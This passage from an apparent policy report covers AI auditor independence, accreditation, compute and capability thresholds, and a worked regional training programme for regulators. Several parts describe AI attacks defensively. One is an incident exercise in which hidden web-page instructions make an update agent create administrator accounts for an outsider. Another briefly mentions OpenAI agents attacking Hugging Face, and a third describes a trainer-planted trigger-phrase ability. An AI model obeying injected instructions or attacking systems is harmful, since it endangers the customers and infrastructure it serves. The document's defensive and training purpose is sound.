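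The developer must give auditors everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the law, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains. It sends state officials a redacted report, and DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to read the full one. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

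The law also lets each developer write its own framework. Stelling and colleagues gave the published frameworks low scores, so an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company had followed its framework even if the framework was weak. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations. For any company the law covers, $3 million is at most 0.6% of yearly revenue.

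Two California laws regulate AI auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for designating verification organisations, including technical expertise and independence, and to decide when to suspend them. Under the final text, on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. Developers may still want to, because a court hearing a claim of harm from an AI system must treat an audit to the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive.

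From 2029, AB 1405 will ban unregistered people from offering or carrying out the audits it covers. Auditors must put their registration number on their advertising, and anyone can report misconduct to the state. The official summary on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists duties of disclosure and independence but no test of technical skill, so registration will be weaker evidence of competence than accreditation.

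Illinois developers need auditors from the day California's criteria are due, which is a year before California has to open its register. The first audits will therefore depend on Illinois's own requirement that auditors have relevant experience. DLA Piper adds that a draft federal bill would license verification organisations nationally, and that Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

In the EU, national authorities designate "notified bodies", outside assessors that may examine certain high-risk systems. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for those systems to the dates in the table (The National Law Review, 2026). Once the duties apply, providers will assess their own systems for most of the listed uses, such as ranking job applicants. Notified bodies will mainly examine some biometric systems and AI in products that already need an outside check, such as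 many medical devices. They have no role in approving general-purpose models, which the EU's AI Office supervises. The law will therefore increase demand for assessors of products such as medical scanners more than for testers of frontier models.

Under the White House accord, the frontier developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026). The agreement is voluntary, so its value depends on whether the companies choose demanding auditors and let them examine models as well as paperwork.

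At a conference in Singapore on 13 October 2026, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, called for minimum standards for AI testing, similar to those in accounting, and for certified independent auditors (The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*). He wants every country to have some capacity for this work, whether it builds AI models or buys them. At the same conference, the White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that cybersecurity "cannot be turned over to the international institutions". Mutual recognition could avoid part of this disagreement, because under it accreditation bodies accept each other's work without a treaty or a central regulator.

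### Countries whose accreditation body does not cover AI

Many countries have no accreditation body, or have one that does not cover AI. Developers there can hire a certifier accredited abroad. Intertek (2025), an international certifier, says its accreditation from the joint accreditation body of Australia and New Zealand lets it certify AI management systems worldwide. BSI (2026), a British certifier, has accreditation from American, British and Dutch bodies.

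Auditors from foreign certifiers may not speak the local language or know the local law, and their fees leave the country without building local skill. A regional accreditation body is a better long-term answer for small countries. Southern Africa already has one, based in Botswana, which accredits laboratories and certifiers in several countries that have no body of their own. It could extend this work to AI by borrowing experienced assessors for its first few cases and pairing them with its own staff. Written training is easy to find, including a free online course described in AIQI's *ISO/IEC 42006 Course*, but assessors also need to watch real audits.

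### The cost for small firms

A certificate can be expensive for a company like the 40-person chatbot developer in Nairobi. Suppose its first audit takes eight days of auditors' time, the two later surveillance audits take three days each, and a day costs $1,500. The company would pay $21,000 over three years, excluding travel. Preparation would probably cost more than the audits, as it did for one of the Kenyan medical laboratories.

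The Singapore Accreditation Council suggests that small firms can win new business by adopting the standard, which is plausible only if their customers ask for certificates, as banks do. The Nairobi firm could cut the cost by combining the AI audit with one for information security, which the rules allow if the auditors still cover everything. Governments can also exempt small firms, as Illinois does with a revenue threshold, and a capacity-building programme could pay for the first audit of a company whose product carries unusual risks.

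Small auditors face costs too. In August 2025 a state agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 100 registered auditors split that cost equally through fees, each would owe $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A university team or a small non-profit could not afford that, so large accounting firms would have less competition. California could avoid this by scaling fees to an auditor's income or paying part of the cost from general taxes.

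### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor that depends on a developer for future contracts has a reason to be lenient. California and Illinois both let developers pay their auditors but ban fees that depend on the result. The earlier Illinois text also bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. These rules stop the most obvious abuses, but the auditor still wants the developer to hire it again.

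Auditors may hope for a job at the company they are auditing. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The official summary of the final law lists only a ban on seeking or accepting a job there during the audit.

Even a non-profit can come to depend on the company it examines. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. METR used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. METR also analysed the evidence with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This does not show that METR softened its findings. But few non-profits could have paid for those credits, so a developer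 can influence how thorough an investigation is by deciding how much help to give.

The best way to keep AI audits honest is to stop developers from choosing and paying their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this approach on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Under the usual system, auditors often falsely reported that factories met pollution limits. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Rechecking would be harder for AI audits, which have nothing as simple to measure as chimney smoke, but governments could copy the central pool and random assignment directly.

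Independence rules also limit how much an auditor can teach. Certifiers are not allowed to advise their clients on AI management, and their auditors can identify a weakness but not recommend a specific solution. If a certifier's own staff have done a client's internal audits, or a related firm has advised the client, the usual safeguard is to wait at least two years before certifying that client. A developer that fails an audit therefore needs help from someone else. Programmes meant to help developers improve should budget for separate advisers and avoid the arrangement in Botswana, where trainers audited the laboratories they had taught.

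BSI has warned of a "wild west" of unchecked AI auditors, in a statement republished by the Association for Advancing Automation as *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*. BSI sells accredited audits, so it benefits if customers share its concern. But buyers can check an accredited certifier with its accreditation body, and they have no similar body to complain to about an unaccredited firm.

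### Standards that fall behind the technology

Standards take years to write, and frontier models change every few months. If a law or contract requires a particular test, developers may keep running it long after it has become outdated. Auditors may also prefer an old test with an agreed method to a better one that a client could dispute.

ISO/IEC 42001 partly avoids this problem because it prescribes management processes and leaves the choice of tests to the company, but this also means that a certificate provides little information about the model. Laboratory accreditation offers a useful compromise called a flexible scope. An accreditation body approves a laboratory's procedure for developing and checking new methods within a defined field, and the laboratory can then update its tests without a new assessment each time. The accreditation body later reviews a sample of the changes.

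SB 813 similarly requires the state agency to review its criteria regularly to account for new technology and practice, and to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know which tests are out of date, but their employers will have to pass the new ones, so the safety experts need enough technical skill to challenge the engineers' advice.

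## How the cases compare, and what could replace a control list in AI

Only two of the six older fields build their training around a list of dangerous items. The last column of the table gives the best evidence of results in each field, usually a score and rarely a measure of harm.

| Field | Who gets training | What triggers a duty | Reward or penalty | Best measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
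| Chemical weapons | Officials, chemists, laboratory staff | Handling listed chemicals above set amounts, or intending any chemical as a weapon | Help with peaceful chemistry, loss of some membership rights | Attendance and graduates' careers |
| Nuclear security | Guards, operators, regulators | Type and quantity of material | Licence conditions, access to nuclear supplies | Progress seen on follow-up visits to individual countries |
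| Medical laboratories | Managers, quality officers | Joining the programme | Stars, accreditation | Average score up from 39% to 64% in 302 laboratories, with no control group |
| Aviation | National inspectors | Certifying airlines and aircraft | Limits or bans on a country's airlines | Average score up from 62% to 69% in ten years |
| Medicines | Regulators' staff | A company's application to sell a product | Public listing, vaccine sales to UN agencies | Maturity levels reached |
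| Cybersecurity | Response teams, officials | Mostly national law | Membership of trusted networks | Better outcomes in countries with higher scores, but no visible effect from national clean-up centres |

All six fields give trainees a written standard to work towards, and most send someone back later to check. They differ most in what triggers a duty. Aviation and medicines do without a control list because airlines must apply for a regulator's approval before carrying passengers, and manufacturers must do the same before selling a medicine. In most countries, developers can train and release an AI model without asking anyone, so an AI regulator can't rely on receiving an application.

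The fields also use training differently. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, point out that the OPCW and IAEA offer help with peaceful chemistry and nuclear energy partly to attract members, so training is a reward for joining. In aviation, help mainly fixes failures that are already costing airlines money. For AI, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests supplying the latest chips only to participants in a common regulatory scheme. This would be a powerful incentive, but it could shut out willing governments that lack the staff to qualify. Any such scheme would have to offer training before restricting chip supply.

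### Five jobs that one list does

A control list determines who has duties, what they must protect, when those duties begin, what inspectors look for and what courses teach. For a given substance, the chemical schedules determine nearly all of this by specifying a name and an amount.

No single tool can replace a control list in AI. The main candidates are training-compute thresholds, capability thresholds, inventories of a developer's assets, required practices and a general-purpose criterion. Much of the disagreement about which is best arises because people expect one of them to serve the purposes of all five.

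### Training compute as a first filter

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, recommends it as the best available proxy for capability before a model is deployed. Training compute tends to rise with capability and cost, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check the estimate.

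An official can estimate training compute from either the hardware or the model. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and run at 40% of that speed for 30 days, they will perform about 10²⁵ operations. For the model in the Nairobi example, multiplying six by 111 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens also gives about 10²⁵. If a developer's chip records and its description of the model give very different answers, the official can ask the developer to explain the difference. Someone with a spreadsheet can learn this method in an afternoon, which is an advantage for a small ministry.

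Compute is therefore a good measure for identifying large developers and for imposing duties early, before there is a model to steal or misuse. It is a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that regulators should use compute to identify models for closer scrutiny, and never to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

EU law mostly follows this approach. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model above the 10²⁵ threshold is only presumed to pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below it. A company can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities don't present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

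Countries have not agreed on where the line should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI treaties, only four of which give numbers. Their limits for prohibited training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Two of the four would prohibit a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and the other two would allow it with a licence or monitoring.

Regulators also cannot easily check what companies report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical means of verifying declared compute or detecting undeclared training runs. Erben and colleagues discuss comparing the two calculations, monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers.

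A developer can also stay below the threshold legally. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that the main threshold regimes impose no duties on inference, the computing a model does when someone uses it. Letting a model reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer, can make up for less training. In Ansari's example, a capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that does more computing for each answer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports disagreement about whether thresholds should count inference. Counting it would close this gap, but a developer can't know in advance how heavily its customers will use a model.

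### How fast a compute threshold decays

Better methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* every year, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations will take 10²⁵/*r*³ after three years, a figure that depends heavily on *r*.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Operations needed after three years |
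|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3-fold | Several earlier estimates | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 6-fold | Central estimate of the benchmark study below | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.0 × 10²² |
| 50-fold | High end of Epoch AI's range | 8.0 × 10¹⁹ |

The original run needs nearly 10,000 of the chips described above for a month, which would cost about $21 million at a rental price of $3 per chip per hour. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, the developer would need about 360 chips three years later, at a cost of roughly $770,000. If it falls sixfold each year, the developer would need about 45 chips, at a cost of less than $100,000, which many university departments could afford. The EU's presumption would not cover either of the cheaper runs, although the resulting models would be as capable as the first.

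The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, an American research organisation. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, then fitted the equation *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*. Here *C* is capability, *F* is training compute, *k* measures how strongly capability rises with compute, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. They estimated *k* at 0.168 and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

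The weak point is *k*, which they estimated from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. One family gives a central estimate of about fourfold and another about twentyfold, and the ranges together run from no improvement to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds published estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its own best guess, which includes the training that follows a model's initial training, is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

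Small developers could catch up faster than these averages, because Ho and colleagues left out models trained on the output of a stronger model, a shortcut called distillation that can save a great deal of compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks specifically at followers, gets the rate in its title by giving subjective weights to different capability levels. Small developers could also catch up more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it reconstructs to two changes that help more as training runs get bigger. If that is right, someone with 45 chips gains less from new methods than a large company does. But the experiments behind this finding used at most 10¹⁸ operations, as Epoch AI points out, so it is uncertain whether the pattern holds at the sizes regulators care about.

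To fix the problem by updating the threshold, a regulator first has to decide what the threshold is for. It would have to fall every year to keep catching the same dangerous capability, but rise to keep picking out the leading developers. Frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At that rate, a threshold that marked the frontier at 10²⁵ would have to be 6.4 × 10²⁶ three years later. If the compute needed for the original capability fell threefold each year, the threshold for catching that capability would by then be about 1,700 times lower.

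Erben and colleagues favor a threshold that tracks the frontier, and suggest setting it to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ already covers more than that, since roughly 30 public models had passed it by April 2025. The law requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but sets no timetable. Raising it would exempt companies that no longer lead, but it would also exempt models that are as capable as they were when the duty began, so a regulator that raises the threshold needs another rule for those models.

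### Capability thresholds and the shortage of testers

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. It doesn't go out of date in the same way, because a model that can help a novice make a pathogen is dangerous however little compute went into it. But it is hard to find out whether a model has reached the threshold.

Anthropic's framework, for example, had a threshold for models that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background create or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Stelling and colleagues found that the framework defined only one threshold in numbers, the one for a dramatic acceleration in AI research, and that the company hadn't explained how it would measure the acceleration.

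Suppose testers give 30 novices a harmless laboratory task with help from a model, and another 30 the same task without it. Twelve succeed with the model and six without it. The difference is 20 percentage points, but the 95% margin of error is about 23 points either way, so the model may have made no difference. The testers have to decide whether to pay for a bigger trial, whether the harmless task is similar enough to the dangerous task it stands for, and whether 20 points would count as "significant" help. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends defining the threshold while designing the test, and having experts agree afterwards on whether the model exceeds it. This advice is sensible, but a government can follow it only if it has experts.

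Many governments have no expert testers. Even the AI safety institutes, which have some of the best public testers in the world, got very different results on the same 13 fraud tasks. Capability thresholds measure something much closer to the danger than compute thresholds do, but they are harder to apply, and a ministry with two specialists can't apply them without outside help. It could rely on another country's results, as small medicines regulators do, but those results would no longer apply once a local company fine-tuned the model.

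Capability tests also have a timing problem, because a developer can test a model properly only once it exists, and by then its weights can be stolen. Strong security that starts only after a test finds dangerous capabilities may come too late. Compute is therefore a better trigger for the first security measures, though capability tests are a better guide to which safeguards should follow.

### An inventory of what a developer holds

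An inventory can identify what is in a developer's building, which neither kind of threshold does. It is the closest AI equivalent to a nuclear operator's stock records. It would list every copy of the weights, with its location, its hash and the people who can open it, as well as training code, sensitive data and test environments. The entry for a test environment should include the approved targets, any connection to outside networks and the person who can shut it down. When somebody has to account for each item, it is easier to find a forgotten copy on an old server or a test network with an open route to the internet.

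Unlike the theft of nuclear material, the theft of model weights does not show up in an inventory. An operator can discover missing plutonium by weighing the stock, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place. AI inspectors therefore need to learn to read access logs and records of data leaving the network, as well as to count files.

An inventory also cannot bring back weights that a developer has released, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel stress in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). The release decision is the developer's last chance to control the weights, so an inventory entry could record who approved the release and which test results they had read.

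A small firm can keep such a record in a spreadsheet, and an official can check a sample of entries without understanding how the models work. However, the inventory does not rank assets by danger, so a developer with 300 models would still need test results, or at least a rough grade for each model, to know where to spend its security budget.

### Practices that an inspector can check

Aviation inspectors check whether an airline maintains its engines and trains its pilots, rather than working from a list of dangerous aircraft. AI developers could likewise be required to test models before release, limit what agents can do, keep logs, report incidents and be able to withdraw a model. An inspector can ask a developer to demonstrate each practice, and trainees can rehearse it in a course. Practices also change more slowly than models, so trainers don't have to rewrite the course after every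 release.

Technology for many of these checks already exists. Ansari examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or control how people use a model after training, and finds that major commercial providers already use the technology behind 15 of them. But these 15 are ready only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skill. None of the 20 is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove the controls built into the model. Training in these practices will therefore mostly help honest companies that lack skill, and will do little to restrain anyone determined to evade the rules.

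Practices need a threshold, or some other rule about scope, to determine which developers have to follow them. Requiring every developer to run specialist biology tests would make a company building a bank chatbot spend money on the wrong risk, but if the tests were optional, the few developers who needed them could skip them.

### A general-purpose criterion for AI

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers unlisted chemicals based on their intended purpose. An AI version would cover a model of any size that someone develops, adapts or supplies for a prohibited purpose. EU law already uses purpose to some extent, since it classifies high-risk systems by their intended use, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. The same article compares a general-purpose model to a jet engine that can go into many different aircraft.

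A rule about intention covers an attacker who misuses an AI model, and perhaps a supplier who ignored obvious warnings, but not a careless developer. A developer may intend its model for office work and still release one that helps a stranger attack a hospital. The rule covers loss of control even less well, because nobody intended the result.

The chemical rule's condition on types and quantities suggests that officials could learn to check whether an AI company's conduct fits its claimed purpose. A company that says it makes a customer-service chatbot should have a good explanation for training it on virology protocols. A seller of automated hacking tools "for security testing" should be able to show that its customers own the systems they test. Trainers could teach this skill with invented cases, some innocent and some not, and score how well officials tell them apart.

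Such a rule won't reveal violations by itself. The Biological Weapons Convention has a general-purpose criterion but no schedules or inspectors. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union secretly ran a weapons programme in breach of the convention until defectors exposed it. A general-purpose criterion is worth having in law because it covers unlisted models, but regulators need another way to decide where to look.

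### The case for a list anyway

Specialised biological models are the best argument for a list. ESM3, which generates proteins, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the EU threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway. General benchmarks may also miss such models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a system trained on certain kinds of data could score poorly on them and still be dangerous in one area.

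Biological AI models are easier to describe than chatbots because they work with recognisable kinds of data, such as protein or DNA sequences. Relatively few groups build the largest ones. A list would let an official in a country without testers look up what a model's developer has to do. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, is a precedent for treating these models separately. It set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold.

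One objection is that fine-tuning can change a model so that it no longer matches its entry on the list. Listing whole families of models, as the chemical schedules do with molecules, would reduce this problem. But a broad family would also include models that design harmless enzymes, so someone would have to set its limits and hear appeals.

Another objection is that the list would burden the people who protect the public, as the intrusion-software listing did. The burden depends mostly on what the list requires. Requiring an export licence for every shared file would slow vaccine research badly. Requiring developers to notify a regulator, test for specified risks and check who is using the most capable versions would be much less of a burden. These lighter requirements would do little about models that are already free to download, but they could cover later ones.

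The hardest problem is keeping the list current. Wassenaar's members agree on changes by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked attempts to update the Wassenaar lists. If one government could block updates to an AI list, the list would quickly become misleading, because officials would take a model's absence from it as a sign of safety. National regulators or a regional body could update their own lists and share them, though the lists would differ somewhat between countries.

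A list of dangerous capabilities is easier to agree on, since an entry such as helping someone build a weapon stays on it when new models come out. The list is useful for planning tests and courses, but it is harder to apply than a list of chemicals. A customs officer can match the name on a drum to a name in the schedule, while an official who reads "can help a novice make a pathogen" still has to find someone who can test for it. The better choice is a short, frequently revised list of biological models with light obligations attached, alongside a list of capabilities for testers to look for.

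### Which substitute can do which job

| Substitute | Who has duties | What to protect | When a duty begins | What an inspector looks for | What a course teaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Large developers only | No | Yes, before training | Chip records that match the declaration | How to estimate compute |
| Capability threshold | Only after testing | How strongly, but not which files | Yes, after testing | Test results, if the inspector can judge them | How to test, for specialists |
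| Asset inventory | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Required practices | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| General-purpose criterion | Everyone | No | When someone has a prohibited purpose | Conduct that doesn't fit the stated purpose | Judgement, through cases |

A country with few specialists can start with inventories and required practices, which its officials can learn to check without running a model. It can copy a compute threshold from another country's law and use capability results from another country's testers, as long as someone is responsible for noticing when either goes out of date. To adopt the general-purpose criterion, it would have to pass a statute but would not need a laboratory.

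None of these substitutes will reliably find a developer who trains a dangerous model on a few dozen rented chips and tells nobody. Control lists don't reliably find secret work either. The nuclear inspection system had detailed categories of material and trained inspectors, yet it was an Iranian opposition group that publicly exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002. A safe way for employees and cloud providers to report what they see would cost a regulator little and would work whichever threshold the law uses.

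## A programme for AI developers and regulators, worked through

Suppose ten neighbouring countries want their AI developers and regulators to work more safely within three years. All figures in this example, including costs, pass marks and targets, are illustrative. Two companies, in different countries, train their own large models. Sixty smaller companies adapt open-weight models, mostly for banks, hospitals and government offices. Four countries have no AI companies. Two regulators have ten technical specialists each, three have five each, and the other five have one each.

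The organisers first have to ask whether skill is what the region lacks. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, count fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia in ten years. They attribute this to a lack of money, arguing that few people learn to evaluate these systems because nobody with influence over them has to pay for an evaluation. Their publisher, the Eticas Foundation, would gain from more demand for audits, but it completed its own evaluations with small teams and modest budgets. Chatham House (2026) points instead to institutions that lack technical capacity and enforcement power. In a Nigerian focus group described in *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries* (2026), one participant's experience was in "traditional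 governance". A region can lack both money and skill, so the programme needs to combine training with incentives to use it.

### Three tracks

| Track | What people learn | What they practise | What they must demonstrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers (20 staff from each) | Dangerous-capability evaluation, protecting weights, containing tests | Testing a model in which trainers have hidden a harmless ability | Find the hidden ability and state the uncertainty; stop a running test within ten minutes of a surprise request |
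| Adapting companies (two staff from each) | Retesting after fine-tuning, agent permissions, logs, incident reports | Fixing weaknesses in their own product | Restore last month's model within four hours; show which tests they repeated after the latest update |
| Regulators (all 40 specialists) | Reading safety reports, commissioning tests, investigating incidents | Working through flawed reports and test transcripts | Find seven of ten errors planted in a safety report, with no more than two false alarms; defend a decision at a mock appeal |

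The hidden ability could be writing in an invented code, but only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Finding it takes much of the same patience as finding a dangerous ability, without teaching anyone anything harmful. In the regulators' exercise, a planted error might be citing a test of an earlier version of the model, or making a claim about every language based on English alone. The exercise limits false alarms because an official could otherwise find all ten errors by objecting to every paragraph.

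Each track has three workshops over nine months. Mentors visit between workshops, as they did in the African laboratory programme. Each small company sends two people so that it keeps the skills if one resigns. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* cites an estimate that 42% of top AI researchers move abroad, so organisers should expect to lose some trainees.

Each track also produces a short incident playbook. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for separate playbooks for providers, deployers and regulators because existing response plans don't fit the particular risks of frontier AI.

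### Why countries without AI companies would join

The four countries without an AI company have at least two reasons to take part. The first is that they import AI. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), World Bank vice president Sangbu Kim said that poorer countries often become passive recipients of systems developed under different conditions. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe one such system, developed with an academic centre on another continent, that gave risk scores to 3.9 million children in an unnamed Latin American country. An audit found that in practice it detected poverty, but nobody released the report. The second reason is that a local business can download and adapt an open-weight model without its government knowing.

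The minister would still be right to refuse the full course. A country that only imports AI has little use for its own testing laboratory. Its one specialist needs to know how to write contract terms, commission a test in local languages and get a harmful system switched off.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard also criticise AI safety institutes for concentrating on frontier models and neglecting systems already in use. The region could make the same mistake. A faulty benefits tool may affect more of its citizens than a frontier model's knowledge of biology, so every regulator would practise on at least one public system already in use and open a complaints line in local languages. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* distinguishes a government's role in global governance from its reach into households, and warns that improving one does not improve the other.

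### Keeping dangerous knowledge in few hands

Training people to find dangerous capabilities could also spread those capabilities. An evaluator who learns to get past a model's safeguards gains a skill an attacker needs, and a good set of biology questions partly shows a weapon-maker what to study. This risk is greater in biology than in hacking, which ordinary security courses already teach. The organisers can limit the risk by dividing the material into three tiers.

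| Tier | Material | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Test design, statistics, reading transcripts, harmless hidden abilities | Anyone, online |
| Restricted | Ways to break safeguards, hacking exercises on isolated networks | About 50 trainees, after identity and employment checks |
| Closed | Questions and detailed results on biological and chemical weapons | Eight vetted specialists, in a secure room that no copies may leave |

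Most regulators need only the open tier. Someone who can tell when a test of a customer-service chatbot uses too small a sample can also tell when a test about pathogens does. The eight specialists would tell regulators what they concluded and how uncertain the conclusion is, without revealing the test questions.

This arrangement is politically difficult because some governments would have to accept conclusions they cannot check. They could each send a vetted official to observe a test, but every observer is one more person who knows the material. Vetting also can't stop a specialist from taking the knowledge to another job. If the region cannot vet people properly or secure the room, it should drop the closed tier and use a foreign institute's results. It would still keep nearly all the training.

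### One incident, three countries

The World Internet Conference found that only seven of 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for sharing risk information across borders and holding joint exercises. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) concludes that people detect incidents too late and that the capacity to respond exists only on paper.

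More than 50 experts spent four hours on a simulated case in the US government's first exercise on AI incidents (Axios, *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). The US cyber agency, CISA, has since held a second and plans to use the lessons in a playbook (*Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*). The region's exercise would last two days to give regulators time to request evidence and change their minds.

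In the scenario, a company in Country A sells an agent that installs software updates for 40 customers across the region. On Saturday afternoon, the company discovers that hidden instructions on a web page made the agent create administrator accounts for an outsider. It reports the incident at 9 a.m. on Monday and lists six affected customers: three in Country A, a water utility and a bank in Country B, and the main public hospital in Country C. The company has deleted the accounts and says it has "no evidence" that anyone used them. It wants to keep the service running because the agent also installs urgent security fixes.

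Country A's regulator has ten specialists and can demand the company's records. Country B's regulator has five and can suspend a system, but it can't demand records from a foreign company. Country C has no AI law and its regulator has one specialist, but the hospital's contract lets the health ministry switch the agent off.

| Time | New information | What a good team does |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | The report gives no dates and no version number for the agent | Asks for both, tells the company to preserve its logs, alerts the other countries |
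| Monday, 1 p.m. | The logs cover 48 hours, but the instructions had been on the web page for nine days | Realises that "no evidence" means little, and contacts all 40 customers |
| Monday, 5 p.m. | A clinic in Country B finds a seventh account, but only if someone has contacted it | Treats the company's list as incomplete |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | The company offers a filter, which stopped 46 of 50 attacks in the regional laboratory | Works out how much risk remains |
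| Tuesday, noon | The hospital's two technicians can't install every update by hand | Reaches a decision and gives reasons |

The filter let through 8% of the attacks. With only 50 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 8% chance of success, ten attempts have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. The filter alone is therefore not enough for an agent that can create administrator accounts.

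Country A could order the company to remove that power for all customers and have a person approve each update. Country B could accept this solution for the bank and clinic but suspend the agent at the water utility until staff have checked every account, because an intruder there could interrupt the water supply. Country C could keep the agent at the hospital, with a technician approving its updates, since unpatched computers would also endanger patients. All three decisions are defensible, but the assessors would deduct marks if Country C copied the suspension without asking who would install the updates.

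Regulators would also practise keeping a company's incident report separate from any punishment. The EU code gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. If the region had adopted these rules, the company would have met either deadline. Regulators should not penalise it for reporting, but they could still investigate why it kept only 48 hours of logs.

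*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that in similar exercises, governments depended on what the developer chose to share, and international negotiations were too slow. Before the exercise, the ten countries should therefore sign an agreement on exchanging records. The agreement also has to specify when one country must alert the others, which is the subject of *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). A simple rule would be to alert everyone when an incident affects two countries or the company can't rule this out.

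*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) suggests scoring each exercise on the time to triage, the uptake of protective measures, how long the compromise lasts and the quality of disclosure. In this case, assessors could record how quickly the regulators agreed on the severity, how many of the 40 customers restricted the agent within a day, how long it took to remove the last unauthorised account, and whether the public warning told people what to do. They would score the same four things the following year in a different scenario.

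### What countries would share

| Each country keeps | The region shares |
|---|---|
| Power to demand records and to restrict or suspend systems | Testing laboratory and closed-tier specialists |
| Public procurement and contract terms | Mentors, translated materials and exercises |
| Complaints and public warnings | A duty desk for incident reports at any hour |
| At least one person who can question a test result | A public register of test results |

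A regulator with one specialist could never staff its own duty desk around the clock. The shared centre should be in a country without a large developer, to reduce the risk that the host protects its own company.

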